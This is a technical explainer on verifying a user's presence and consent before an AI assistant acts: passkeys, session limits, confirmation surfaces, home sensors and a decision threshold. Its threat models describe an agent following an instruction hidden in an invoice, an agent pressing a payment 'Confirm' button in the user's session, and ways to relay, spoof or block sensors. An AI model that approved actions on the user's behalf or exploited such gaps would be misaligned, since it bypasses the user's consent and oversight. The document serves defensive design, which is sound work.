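A server can make verification required, preferred or discouraged. The default is "preferred", which lets a sign-in succeed even if the device doesn't perform verification. A developer who keeps the default may think a payment needs Ruth's fingerprint when an unverified touch from the lodger could be enough. For a payment, the server should require verification and reject any response without the flag.

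Even a verified response doesn't identify Ruth to the bank. According to W3C, two or more verified sign-ins with one passkey indicate that the same user made them all, but that "user" may be several people who share the device. The verified flag also doesn't count as a separate factor the first time a passkey produces it, because the bank has no reason yet to trust that device's check. If the lodger found Ruth's bank account open and added his own passkey, his fingerprint would then produce a valid verified flag on her account.

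The bank can prevent this by making anyone who adds a passkey authenticate again first. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require this, at either the highest level the account offers or the level at which the new passkey will be used, whichever is lower. They also require the bank to notify the account holder through a separate channel, so Ruth would find out if the lodger did manage to add a passkey.

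The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. The authenticator may be a separate piece of secure hardware, a program on the same computer, or a program that keeps its keys on a server. Someone could write a program that sets both flags with nobody present. Some authenticators provide an attestation at registration, a signed statement of their make and model, which lets the bank distinguish a hardware key from a program and decide which to accept.

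A passkey response also doesn't show where Ruth is. A phone can answer for a nearby computer over a wireless link, and NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres, the most it expects from Bluetooth. Ruth could approve a sign-in on the kitchen screen from a café down the street. That is fine for a payment but not for a request to unlock the front door for the person standing there.

### Why the challenge should name the payee and the amount

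A general sign-in opens a session, and every later action in that session relies on it. If Ruth signs in at noon to check her balance, the bank has no separate evidence that she wanted to pay Daniel 400 pounds at four. A signature that covers Daniel's name and the amount is evidence for that payment only.

European payment law already requires this link between approval and payment, known as dynamic linking. Delitz (2024) explains in *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* that each authentication code must belong to one amount and one payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

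The simplest way to do this with a passkey is to write the payment details into the challenge, but W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) lists three objections. This misuses the challenge, which exists to stop replay. There is no common format, so each bank would have to invent one. Most importantly for consent, browsers have no prescribed way to display a challenge's contents, so Ruth could touch the sensor believing she was signing in while the challenge named a payment to a stranger. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a set of slides from a security consultancy, mentions the same confusion, where someone could misuse a payment approval as a login or a login as a payment approval.

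Secure Payment Confirmation takes the payment details out of the challenge and has the browser show them. The bank supplies a fresh challenge and a list of Ruth's passkeys. The browser then shows the payee, the amount and the card in its own window. If Ruth agrees, she completes the usual passkey check, and the browser adds the displayed details to the client data before the authenticator signs. The bank compares the signed details with the payment it has been asked to make and pays only if they match. A script on the shop's page can't skip the window or edit the details.

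Some passkeys sync across all of a person's devices, so a valid signature may have come from Ruth's phone or from the tablet in the living room. The browser can help distinguish between them by adding a second signature with a key that never leaves one device. If the bank has not seen that key before, it can ask for further evidence before it pays.

The specification is still a draft and needs two independent browser implementations before it can advance. It lets browsers open the payment window without a click, so the window's appearance doesn't show that Ruth asked to pay. Her signature shows that the browser displayed Daniel's name and that someone passed the check, but she may have touched the sensor without reading.

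### How old a sign-in may be

NIST's *Session Management* explains that people who face constant checks find workarounds, such as storing the PIN where software can enter it, and the check then no longer proves that the person is present. Asking Ruth for a fingerprint at every step could encourage such workarounds, even though it seems the safest rule in theory. Services therefore keep a session open after a sign-in, with two limits. An overall limit ends the session a fixed time after the last authentication, and an inactivity limit ends it when the person has done nothing for a while.

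NIST sets these limits for three levels of assurance.

| Level | Evidence at sign-in | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days (recommended) | Optional |
| 2 | Two different factors, such as a security key and a PIN | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | Two factors, one of them a key that nobody can copy out of its hardware | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

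After an inactivity timeout at level 2, a user can resume the session with only a password or biometric check if its overall time limit hasn't passed. Level 3 requires the full sign-in again and excludes synchronised passkeys because their keys can leave the device.

These limits are reasonable for someone reading her own records, but long for an agent with a payment tool. A level 2 session may be 23 hours old when the assistant uses it, and Ruth may have left the room 50 minutes ago. It is better to treat an open session as permission to look things up and to require a new check before any payment.

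Agents often don't have a session of this kind. They hold an access token, which lets a program use a service on someone's behalf and can remain valid long after that person has gone. NIST forbids services to treat such a token as a sign of the person's presence unless other signals support it. Many organisations make this confusion likely by not giving agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations did so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared access keys and the rest used credentials inherited from people. When an agent uses an employee's credentials, a log entry with the employee's name may record only what a program did.

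### Reading the time and method of a sign-in

Services often leave the sign-in to another company, as when a website offers "Sign in with Google". OpenID Connect is a widely used standard for this. The company that checks the person sends the service an ID token, a signed record of the sign-in. OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* defines several fields that help an agent judge how fresh and how strong that sign-in was:

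- `auth_time` is the time when the person last authenticated.
- `iat` is the time when the provider issued the token.
- `amr` lists the methods, for example a password and a one-time code.
- `acr` gives the level of assurance that the sign-in reached.

The two times are easy to confuse. If Ruth signed in at eight in the morning and a website requests a token at four, the provider may issue one at four on the strength of the morning's sign-in. Its `iat` is a few seconds old and its `auth_time` is eight hours old. The test for recent authentication must therefore use the second value:

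current time − `auth_time` ≤ the longest age the action allows

The provider may leave `auth_time` out unless the service asks for it, which the service can do by sending `max_age`, a limit in seconds. With a `max_age` of 300, the provider must try to authenticate Ruth again if more than five minutes have passed since it last did so, and it must include `auth_time` in the token. A limit of zero has the same effect as `prompt=login`, which asks for a new sign-in every time. With `prompt=none`, the provider shows no screen and returns either a token from an existing session or an error, so a token obtained this way can't show that anyone is at the keyboard.

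The fields for method and level are optional, and both companies have to agree on what the values mean. The exception is an `acr` of "0", which always means there is no confidence that the same person is actually there. The OpenID Foundation advises against using it for anything of monetary value.

A forced sign-out at the website doesn't guarantee a new check either. The provider keeps its own session, and if that session is still open, the provider can send the website a new token without involving Ruth. NIST therefore leaves the website to decide whether the person has authenticated again.

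### When the agent does the clicking

Suppose Ruth also lets the assistant operate her laptop. The assistant views the screen and produces its own mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The laptop may then record an afternoon of activity while Ruth is at work, and a website that receives the clicks may be unable to distinguish them from hers.

This undermines the inactivity limit. Under NIST's rules, activity in a session resets the timer. The rules are meant to cover the person's activity, but a server that counts every page request will count the agent's too. An agent that checks the account every ten minutes would keep Ruth's session open until the overall limit ended it. The software that passes the agent's clicks to the laptop can label them as it produces them. Then only input without that label, or only gestures that the agent cannot make, should reset the timer.

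A confirmation button is a more direct problem because the agent may be able to press it. If the question "Pay Daniel 400 pounds?" appears on the screen that the agent operates, the agent may click "Confirm" without any intent to deceive, because that is the next step in completing the payment. The record then shows a click on "Confirm" in Ruth's session, which looks exactly like her permission. A PIN doesn't help if the agent can type it, and the agent may have the PIN from an earlier task or a saved note.

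NIST's requirement for authentication intent fits agents well, though it was written to stop malware on a computer from using an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. The person must respond explicitly to each authentication request, and the authenticator itself must establish that they did, for instance through a button on a security key or a PIN entered again. NIST requires intent at level 3 and recommends it at level 2.

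Face recognition alone may not meet the requirement, because a front camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else. NIST's remedy is an additional button, either physical or on-screen. On a laptop that an agent operates, only a physical button helps, because the agent could press an on-screen one itself. It could request a payment and press the button while Ruth read the news in front of the camera, and face recognition would complete the approval.

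### A confirmation surface the agent cannot operate

The person should therefore confirm somewhere the agent has no control. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases made by agents, assigns this step to a separate role called the Trusted Surface. The shopping agent assembles the purchase and passes it to the Trusted Surface, which shows it to the user, obtains informed consent and returns a signed mandate.

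AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker throughout. The merchant signs its own description of the purchase, and the mandate contains a hash of that description. If the agent showed Ruth one basket and tried to buy another, the merchant would find that the hashes differed. All these checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, even when a language model handles the rest of the merchant's side.

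The Trusted Surface must also be "non-agentic", which means that no language model handles its communication or any of its processing. A window written in ordinary code could meet this condition and still open on Ruth's laptop, where the agent could operate it. A safe surface must also prevent the agent from pressing its controls or changing what it displays. Common places to confirm a payment differ in whether they prevent each of these.

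| Where Ruth confirms | Can the agent press the button? | Can the agent change what she reads? |
|---|---|---|
| A button in a chat or web page on the laptop | Yes | Yes, if it can edit the page or write the message |
| The browser's payment window on the laptop, followed by a fingerprint | It may press the button but can't supply the finger | Not through the page, but possibly if it controls the browser itself |
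| A security key without a screen | No | Yes, because she reads the details on the laptop |
| Her phone, if the agent has no access to it | No | No, if the phone gets the details from the bank |

Software cannot supply the touch that a security key requires, but a key without a display relies on the computer to show the prompt, as W3C notes. Ruth could touch the key for what the laptop presents as a sign-in while the agent has requested something else. Her touch would be genuine, but it would not show that she had approved the payment.

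A phone solves this problem only if it stays separate from the agent. If the phone displays a summary that the agent wrote, Ruth approves the agent's description of the payment, which may be wrong. If she mirrors the phone's screen on the laptop, the agent may be able to press the button. The agent must also be unable to use the signing key, or it could skip the phone and request the signature directly.

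### Stolen sessions

A session cookie usually works for anyone who has a copy. A thief who takes the bank's cookie from Ruth's browser doesn't need her password or passkey, because the bank asks for those only at sign-in. To the bank, the thief's requests look like part of Ruth's open session.

The newest defence is to tie the session to the device. The browser uses a cryptographic key to prove that it still holds the secret, instead of just presenting the secret, and it can keep the key in protected storage. A cookie copied to a thief's computer then won't work. NIST describes this technique as emerging and applies its time limits to these sessions too. It also lets services monitor a session for signs of fraud and ask for a new sign-in if they find any, but warns that most of the characteristics they might monitor have privacy implications.

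A device-bound session can't keep out a program running on Ruth's own laptop, because the program can use the session there. That includes an agent that has followed an instruction in an invoice. If each payment needs a new signature over the payee and the amount, a thief who steals the session can still see her balance and past payments but can't use it to send money.

### Borrowed phones

If Ruth leaves her phone unlocked on the counter, the lodger can send messages as her from her chat app without stealing a session.

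NIST requires that unlocking the phone not release the key by itself, so the person has to enter the PIN or scan a finger again to authenticate. The lodger can read Ruth's messages but has to pass a new check to approve the payment. The rule exempts phones that an organisation manages and that lock after a short time.

However, both steps may use the same PIN. If they do, and the lodger has watched Ruth unlock her phone, he can pass the second check too. NIST limits wrong entries to ten in a row, which stops him from guessing the PIN but doesn't help if he has seen it. A separate PIN for payments would help, and so would a biometric check, unless Ruth has enrolled the lodger's finger so that he can change the music. If she has told him the PIN, the check doesn't protect her. NIST says its levels protect against theft and aren't meant to stop people from willingly sharing their credentials,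 which very few technical controls can detect.

### Coercion

If someone stands beside Ruth and orders her to approve the payment, all the signals are still accurate, because she is present, the fingerprint and phone are hers, and the signature covers the right payee and amount. These signals cannot show whether she was free to refuse, and a better sensor or a longer key would not change that.

The defence has to limit what a forced approval can achieve. The bank can cap payments to new payees, delay large ones, or require a second person's consent, and Ruth can cancel a delayed payment once she is safe. She could also use a duress PIN, which appears to work but blocks the payment or raises an alarm, though this fails if the person forcing her knows about it. The assistant shouldn't ask aloud whether someone is forcing her, because that person would hear the question.

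These measures leave small immediate payments exposed. They also do little against someone who lives with Ruth and can wait out the delay, or who routinely checks her phone and would see the cancellation.

### How the signals compare

The session time limits in this table follow NIST. The other times are suggestions for an agent that can spend money, and they can be longer for less harmful actions.

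| Signal | What it proves | How long it stays good | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live session token | Someone signed in earlier | 12 hours to 30 days for routine access, and no time at all as proof of presence | A thief or an agent uses it |
| Unlocked screen | Someone unlocked the device | Until that person puts it down | Somebody else picks it up |
| Recent keyboard or mouse activity | Input reached the device | About a minute | An agent produced the input |
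| Tap on a security key | Somebody touched the key | One challenge | Anyone can tap, perhaps without knowing what for |
| PIN or biometric check on the device | Someone who can pass the device's check was there | One challenge, or a few minutes for minor follow-up requests | A shared or observed PIN, or another person's enrolled finger |
| Signature over the exact action, after a PIN or biometric check | Someone who passed the check released the key for this payee and amount | One payment, within a few minutes of the challenge | The person didn't read the details, or wasn't free to refuse |

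## Sensors and surroundings as evidence of presence

A signature from Ruth's phone doesn't show where she is. If a voice in the kitchen asks the assistant to open the front door, switch off the security camera or read out her messages, the assistant has to work out who is in the flat from sensors such as radios, microphones, cameras and motion detectors.

A sensor measures something physical, and software infers from the measurement that a person is there. Either step can fail.

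| Signal | What the device measures | What the assistant may infer | An ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth or Wi-Fi proximity | Strength of a phone's radio signal | Ruth is close by | Ruth went out without her phone |
| Ultra-wideband proximity | Travel time of a radio signal | Ruth is within a few metres | The phone is charging in the kitchen and Ruth is in bed |
| Location | The phone's coordinates | Ruth is at home | Ruth is visiting the flat upstairs |
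| Voice | Sound at the microphone | Ruth is speaking | Her sister is speaking |
| Face | An image, sometimes with depth | Ruth is in front of the camera | The room is too dark to recognise her |
| Motion and occupancy | Changes in heat, pressure, sound or air | Somebody is in the room | Ruth is sitting still |
| Learned patterns | Use of household devices over some minutes | Ruth is the one using them | Two people have similar habits |

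A review by He and colleagues covers sensor evidence for homes where permission depends on the situation, as when a child may watch television only while a parent is nearby. They searched ten years of conference papers, kept 36, and added older papers and commercial products. From these they identified 94 pairs of a sensor and a situation it might detect, such as a pressure mat and an empty room. They took error rates from the original papers and manufacturers. They rated security through discussion, without laboratory tests, so the ratings show only which designs look open to attack in principle.

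The unskilled household attacker at the centre of their threat model knows where the sensors are and can cover, move or unplug them.

### Phone proximity

Bluetooth and Wi-Fi systems often judge distance by signal strength, because a signal weakens as it travels. But walls and bodies weaken it too, and an attacker can amplify it. Conti and Lal (2018), in *Context-based Co-presence Detection Techniques*, therefore regard signal strength as poor protection against relay attacks.

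In a relay attack, one device near Ruth's phone and another near the front door pass messages between the phone and the lock. The lock sends a fresh challenge and gets a genuine answer from the right key. Encryption doesn't help, because the two devices never need to read the messages. Conti and Lal cite relay attacks on keyless cars that worked over 50 metres on ten models from eight manufacturers. Other researchers relayed a contactless exchange over more than 110 metres with three phones, and one team managed more than 300 miles.

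A better defence measures how long the answer takes. Ultra-wideband radio suits this because its very short pulses have a precise arrival time. The lock sends a challenge, the phone replies after a known delay, and the lock calculates:

distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − reply delay) ÷ 2

A relay adds time, so it makes the phone seem farther away. The reply must depend on a secret key and an unpredictable challenge, or an attacker could send it early and make the phone seem nearer. The timing must also be accurate, because an error of a millionth of a second in the lock's estimate of the reply delay makes the distance wrong by 150 metres.

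For this reason, Conti and Lal doubted that ordinary phones could use the method. Many newer phones have ultra-wideband hardware that records the times itself, which removes much of the objection. An older phone that offers only signal strength gives a door lock weaker evidence than a phone that supports secure ranging (protected distance measurement).

Even a perfect measurement gives only the distance to Ruth's phone, which the lodger may have picked up. An ordinary failure such as a flat battery causes the opposite error, making Ruth seem absent while she stands in front of the speaker.

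### Comparing the surroundings of two devices

Before phones could measure distance securely, researchers tried to tell whether two devices were close together by comparing their surroundings. If Ruth's phone and the speaker are in the same room, they should record similar sounds, radio networks and temperatures. Both devices record for a short time, and a program compares the recordings. A relay that only passes on messages would fail, because the phone's surroundings would differ from the speaker's.

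That defence assumes an attacker can't change the surroundings. Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries*, tested the assumption with cheap, everyday equipment. They manipulated readings of sound, Wi-Fi, temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and air pressure. For Bluetooth, they relied on earlier demonstrations. They held a temperature reading within 0.3 degrees of a target for more than a minute. They also shifted an altitude reading, which the sensor calculates from air pressure, by more than 60 metres without moving the sensor. The attacker has to work unobserved beside one of the devices, which is realistic if the device is a parked car or a speaker in an empty kitchen.

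Sound was the easiest signal to copy. Shrestha and colleagues streamed the noise around one phone to a place near a second device. Over Wi-Fi, the system wrongly accepted that the two devices were together in every trial under four combinations of background noise, in 20% of trials when both places had only low-frequency noise, and in none under the remaining combinations. Over a mobile connection, the rate of wrong acceptance ranged from 0% to 60%. The attack failed where the second device was in high-frequency noise, so the researchers suggest that the device emit a brief high-pitched sound during each check.

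They then examined systems that use several sensors and compared two ways of combining the sensors. In one, a single classifier receives all the measurements. In the other, each sensor produces its own result, and the system uses the majority result. The physical system in the table uses temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and altitude.

| System | Manipulated sensors | False accepts, single classifier | False accepts, majority vote |
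|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi | None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| | Sound | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| | Bluetooth | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| | Wi-Fi | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| | Sound and Bluetooth | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| | Sound and Wi-Fi | 100% | 96.0% |
| Physical | None | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| | Altitude | 55.1% | 33.1% |

The single classifier relied on Wi-Fi, so an attacker who copied the Wi-Fi readings was accepted almost every time. It resisted false sound and Bluetooth readings only because the Wi-Fi readings were still genuine. Voting restored most of the protection against the Wi-Fi attack, but it raised false rejects from 1.4% to 12.0% when nobody was attacking. It also failed when the attacker controlled two of the three sensors, because two votes are a majority.

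Using all seven sensors did not solve the problem. Bluetooth was one of the dominant signals in that data, and manipulating it alone raised the single classifier's false accepts from 3.0% to 100%. Shrestha and colleagues then combined the sensors by vote, in three groups covering sound, radio and physical conditions. With voting, manipulating Bluetooth raised false accepts from 6.9% to 36.9%. When the attacker controlled both sound and Bluetooth, the rate rose above 97.5%.

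These results show the effect of a successful manipulation, but not how often an attempt would succeed. For the combined systems, the researchers altered recorded data as if the attacker had already matched the chosen readings. The seven-sensor data set is also small, with 538 samples that two people collected over ten days. Still, the dominant sensor changed from one data set to the next, so a designer cannot know which signal a classifier relies on without manipulating each one in turn.

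### Location

When a phone's coordinates place it near Ruth's address, many home systems treat this as proof that she is at home. *Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2018) describes how the smart-home platforms Nest and SmartThings did so. Entering and leaving an area were among the three most common triggers in 15,000 automation rules that the researchers collected from IFTTT, a service that connects devices through "if this, then that" rules.

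They describe geofencing, which draws a virtual boundary around the home and detects when the phone crosses it, as unreliable and inaccurate. Two systems can also give conflicting results. A door lock may recognise Ruth as she comes in while the heating, which relies on her phone's position, still registers her as away.

Someone who controls the phone may be able to report a false position. Ruth could do this herself to get documents that her employer's agent releases only while she is in the office. Conti and Lal call it distance fraud when the owner of a genuine device misstates its distance. A valid key doesn't prevent this, because the dishonest person is its rightful holder. Location is reasonable evidence for turning on the heating, but it is too coarse for opening a door and doesn't show who is carrying the phone.

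### Voice

Speaker recognition compares the sound at the microphone with a stored model of Ruth's voice. A paper by He and colleagues lists an error of 5% to 6% for a system that used only a microphone, and 0.1% for one that also used inertial sensors, which measure movement. When Ruth wears the movement sensor, the speech the microphone picks up has to match the vibrations of her body, which a loudspeaker across the room can't produce. But she has to wear the sensor whenever she wants to talk to the assistant.

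In 2021, many widely used voice systems accepted simple recordings, and some did not check who was speaking at all. One remedy was to ask the speaker for a random phrase, because an impostor, such as a lodger, was unlikely to have a recording of the authorised person saying it.

Voice cloning has weakened that remedy. Software can now generate new sentences in a person's voice from a short sample, so the right phrase in the right voice no longer shows that Ruth is speaking. He et al. already mentioned ready-made voice-morphing software as an added risk. The error rates they list cover ordinary confusion between speakers, not resistance to cloned speech.

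When a request would harm Ruth if the lodger made it, the assistant should therefore treat a matching voice only as a reason to contact her.

### Face

Face recognition error rates vary widely with the hardware. He et al. list less than 0.001% for Apple's Face ID, which uses a depth camera, and 4.7% for a system that combined a phone's ordinary camera with its light and movement sensors. The two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from a manufacturer and the second from a research prototype. Manufacturers' rates also usually describe the chance that a random stranger will match, and exclude relatives and people who deliberately try to fool the system.

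A photograph could once fool many face recognition systems, because they measured neither depth nor signs of life. Photographs of Ruth are easy to find in her home. A system with a depth camera rejects a flat picture, and a liveness check may require the person to blink or turn their head.

Both defences examine what is in front of the lens. An attacker who injects video bypasses the lens by feeding false images directly to the software that reads the camera. The depth camera then gives no protection, and a generated face can blink and turn on request. A bank that receives video from Ruth's laptop therefore needs proof that the images came from a particular camera. Alternatively, it can ignore the video and accept a signature that her phone makes after checking her face in its own protected hardware.

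The lodger is unlikely to inject video, but he could hold up a photograph to the camera. According to He and colleagues, outsiders with technical skill, such as a group of burglars, can be expected to use specially made glasses or stickers that mislead the recogniser. The burglars could reuse the same design on every camera in a street.

### Motion and occupancy

A typical motion detector responds to changes in infrared radiation, which people give off as heat. It can't identify anyone, and it soon resets after a detection. Other occupancy sensors measure weight on the floor, movement through a doorway or carbon dioxide in the air. He et al. list errors of about 7% to 10% for several floor and doorway systems.

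A motion detector may miss Ruth if she falls asleep on the sofa, and almost anything warm that moves will set it off. Carbon dioxide lingers after she has left, so a sensor that measures it may still indicate that she is there. Occupancy sensors like these are useful for deciding whether to speak, turn on a light or wait for an answer, but they can't support a request that only Ruth may make.

### Absence and non-detection

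Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to read her private messages aloud only when nobody else is in the kitchen. The lodger sticks paper over the kitchen's motion sensor and stands in the doorway to listen. The sensor detects no movement, so the assistant starts to read.

The sensor would also have shown nothing if the room had been empty, the lodger had kept still or the battery had died, and only an empty room satisfies Ruth's rule.

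A small calculation shows how much a blocked sensor matters. Let *m* be the chance that a working sensor misses a person, and *b* the chance that somebody has blocked it. If a person is in the room, the chance that the sensor detects nothing is:

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*

With *m* at 10% and no blocking, the chance of no detection in an occupied room is 10%. If an empty room always produces no detection, that result is ten times as likely in an empty room as in an occupied one. With a 20% chance of blocking, the formula gives 28%, and the ratio falls to about 3.6. If the lodger has certainly covered the sensor, the ratio is 1, and the lack of a detection is no evidence either way. The calculation therefore depends on who might want the room to seem empty, as well as on the sensor's ordinary error rate.

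He and colleagues judged 64 of their 94 pairs (68.1%) to be open to this kind of blocking. Paper or glass stops much of the infrared radiation that a motion detector needs, and loud music drowns out a microphone. Blocking is also hard to notice because a covered sensor gives the same readings as it would when nothing is happening, so the household may find out only after the attacker has got what they wanted.

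Avoiding recognition defeats rules that allow something unless the sensor detects a person. Under the rule "Anyone except a child may use the stove", for example, a child who goes unrecognised can use it. Defences against false faces and voices don't help, because designers built them to stop impersonation, and this attacker only needs to go unrecognised.

Ruth can reverse the rule so that missing evidence leads to a refusal. The assistant would then read her messages only if working sensors showed her alone in the room. The reversed rule suits lights less well, because wrongly refusing a request leaves someone in the dark, while wrongly allowing one does hardly any harm. He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people wanted locks to refuse unknown users but preferred lights to obey them.

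The assistant's software should therefore store one of three values for the kitchen, "occupied", "empty" or "unknown", and use "unknown" whenever a reading is old or missing. It can set the value to "empty" if a camera shows the familiar background with nobody in front of it, but a status message reporting a full battery isn't enough. Using different kinds of sensors also helps, because to hide from a motion detector, a pressure mat and a microphone, the lodger would have to defeat all three at about the same time, and a contradiction between their readings could alert Ruth.

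### Checking a reported state against other devices

Many smart-home platforms summarise such evidence in a single value, "home" or "away", which other devices act on. Any connected service with the right permission can change this value, whether or not anyone has come home, but an AI agent may treat it as fact.

Kafle, Jagtap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser*, describe how a burglar could turn off a security camera without having access to it. He takes over a poorly protected service, such as the app for a smart switch, and uses it to change the smart home's home/away setting to "home". The camera then turns itself off because its owner doesn't want it to film her at home.

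HomeEndorser checks such a change against recent events at the doors. A typical rule has this form:

allow "home" if (front door unlocked AND motion at front door) OR (back door unlocked AND motion at back door)

1. A service asks the platform to change "away" to "home".
2. HomeEndorser intercepts the request and finds the rule that fits the devices in this home.
3. It looks up the most recent change in each device. The current state would be misleading, because the motion detector may have reset by the time the request arrives.
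4. It ignores changes older than a set limit, for instance one minute.
5. If the remaining events satisfy the rule, it allows the change. Otherwise it refuses and notifies the user.

The rule uses only readings that connected services cannot write, or that platforms restrict tightly, such as the state of a door lock. It also distinguishes a door unlocked with a code from one opened from inside, so the agent can't mistake Ruth's departure for her arrival. The rule requires both the lock and the motion detector because a burglar might trigger the detector from outside, but this would not unlock the door.

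Kafle and colleagues tested HomeEndorser in a flat with seven real devices and four simulated ones. It blocked both of their attempts to turn off the camera through a false report. In ten ordinary situations, it never refused a change it should have allowed. In one, a resident unlocked the door, took a phone call and left without going in. Her tracking service reported her as home, but HomeEndorser correctly refused the change because nobody had passed the motion detector. The check added less than a millisecond.

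Ten situations are too few to estimate how often the system would fail over months of use. The researchers derived 1,023 rules for the "home" value from ten kinds of evidence, and 1,023 is the number of ways to choose at least one item from ten (2¹⁰ − 1). The method can therefore suit many combinations of devices, but the rules do not replace further tests.

HomeEndorser guards against a remote attacker and assumes that the devices report accurately. If one goes offline, the system falls back on a rule that needs fewer devices, so someone in the flat could weaken the check by unplugging a sensor. The lodger can also satisfy the rule by coming home. The assistant may then conclude that somebody has arrived, but it needs to know whose code opened the door before it concludes that the person is Ruth.

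HomeEndorser doesn't check changes made on the platform's own dashboard, because it treats them as the user's explicit wish. This is sensible when only people use the dashboard, but an agent operating it could set the value to "home" without any check. The platform should therefore handle the agent's changes like those of any other connected service.

### Learned household patterns

People use their homes in different ways. Ruth may boil the kettle and put on the radio, while the lodger watches television. In *The House That Knows You*, Ongun, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues (2019) tested whether such habits could identify a person. They set up a university laboratory as a studio flat with 15 connected devices, including voice assistants, televisions and kitchen appliances. Ten participants used it over three weeks, each alone for at least 15 minutes at a time.

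The system recorded network traffic from the devices. It used the time, size, direction and destination of each data packet but not the contents. From these records it calculated 420 measures of how someone had used the devices over a recent period, such as the average packet size for the television. A classifier then gave each known person a score:

score of person *i* = probability that *i* is in the room, given the traffic of the last *t* minutes

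The researchers tried periods of 5 to 30 minutes, and 25 minutes worked best. For the six participants with enough data, the best single model reached 81% precision and 80% recall. Precision is the share of the system's identifications of a person that are correct, and recall is the share of that person's actual visits that it identifies.

Ongun and colleagues then added a second model, which used the internet domains that the devices contacted. The system gave a score only when both models identified the same person. This raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.86, but left 32 of 105 cases without an answer. When the researchers removed one participant, whom the system often confused with another, the F1 score rose to 0.97, with 16 of 91 cases unanswered.

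The 0.97 overstates how well the system performs. One participant supplied 48 of the 75 scored cases, and the system identified all 48 correctly. It was right in only four of six cases for another participant. A real household also can't exclude the person who is hardest to recognise.

The design also handles strangers poorly, because the scores of the known people always add up to 1. If a guest is alone in the flat, the system still divides the whole probability among the residents, and it may name Ruth with some confidence because the guest also likes the radio. Nobody in the study tried to imitate another person, and no two people were in the room together.

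Even a correct answer describes the past 25 minutes and may not apply to the person speaking now. If Ruth has spent the afternoon in the kitchen and has just left, the lodger gets her score when he walks in. Ongun and colleagues suggest that a high-value payment might require a score of 0.95 and a second check, such as a text message. The second check would provide most of the protection. The pattern of device use is more useful as a warning when it looks nothing like Ruth's but a speaker claims to be her.

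### Who gets wrongly rejected

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. In Ongun and colleagues' test, one of the simpler models recognised one participant in 47 of 48 cases and another in only 4 of 14. If the second person lived in the flat, the system would usually fail to recognise them, while the other residents might think it worked well.

Age and disability can have similar effects. According to He and colleagues, most research on recognising people by their walk leaves out those with walking disabilities. Their ratings of how often a biometric system needs new training data assume an adult whose features stay the same, but children's faces and voices change as they grow. Illness can make a voice hoarse within a day, and an injury can change someone's walk, so the system may reject Ruth just when she most needs its help.

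Rules about age are hard to enforce by estimating age from a person's face. The face-based estimates that He and colleagues list are wrong by roughly two and a half to six years on average, which is too much to tell a 16-year-old from an adult. The researchers suggest recording each resident's age at set-up, which avoids the estimate but still requires the system to recognise the resident.

Twins mostly cause false accepts. He et al. mention a man who got past a voice-recognition system by imitating his twin, and research in which identical twins deceived face recognition. A stricter threshold might keep a user's twin out, but it would also reject the user more often. For twins, a PIN or a key on a phone distinguishes them better than any biometric.

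Everyone therefore needs a second way to identify themselves that is as secure as the first. If the assistant accepts a spoken name whenever voice recognition fails, the lodger can make it fail and then give someone else's name. A person who can't use the voice check could approve requests on a phone or press a personal security key. Ruth should be able to choose one of these in advance, so that she doesn't have to fail the voice check each time.

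### The privacy cost of constant sensing

Sensors used to detect Ruth also observe everyone else. He et al. found that only 25 of the 94 pairs collected no more data than the task required. Another 31 collected unnecessary but non-sensitive data, and the remaining 38 collected unnecessary sensitive data, mostly sound or video. For example, a microphone that detects whether a room is occupied can also record conversations there.

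Much of this data could stay in the home. In a 2021 assessment, 75 of the 94 pairs could work without cloud storage, though 10 of the 14 camera-based methods needed it. The assessment covered what each method required, and manufacturers may upload more than that. More capable home devices may also have reduced the cameras' need for the cloud since then.

A lock that only needs to check whether Ruth is at home may receive her coordinates all day, and so may every other device with the same rule. Schuster and colleagues propose giving her phone's position only to a separate program, which they call an environmental situation oracle. This program reports to the other devices only whether Ruth is at home. An assistant can use the same arrangement, since it rarely needs her location when she is out.

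Even if the system stores only yes-or-no answers, a year of "home" and "away" entries would show the lodger when the flat is usually empty. Ongun and colleagues kept their analysis in the home and ignored the contents of messages, but their method still builds a profile of each resident's habits. But deleting all logs immediately would make it harder to detect a covered sensor or a false report. He and colleagues suggest an automatic review that tells residents about contradictions, such as motion in a supposedly empty home, without making them search through one another's records.

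Some protections for bystanders weaken the presence check. If a visitor's device jams the microphone or software blurs faces, the assistant may miss an intruder or mistake one for a resident. When sound or faces are obscured this way, it should mark the room as "unknown" rather than empty.

For most requests in Ruth's kitchen, the assistant can avoid the trade-off by sensing less. It doesn't need a camera to play music, and it can use her phone to confirm a payment. A door lock needs to measure the phone's distance only for a few seconds, when someone asks to come in.

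## How to combine signals and set the threshold for acting

An assistant often has several uncertain signals at once. It may have heard a voice like Ruth's and found her phone on the home network. To decide whether to carry out a request, it needs an estimate of how likely it is that Ruth is asking, and a threshold for acting. That threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### When acting costs less than asking

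Let *p* be the probability that the requester is the authorised principal, *L* the loss if it is someone else, and *c* the cost of asking the principal, which is mostly her time and attention. If the assistant acts at once, it loses nothing with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*:

expected loss from acting = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *L* = (1 − *p*) × *L*

If it asks first, it pays *c* whoever made the request, but a good question stops an impostor. It should therefore act without asking only if

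(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

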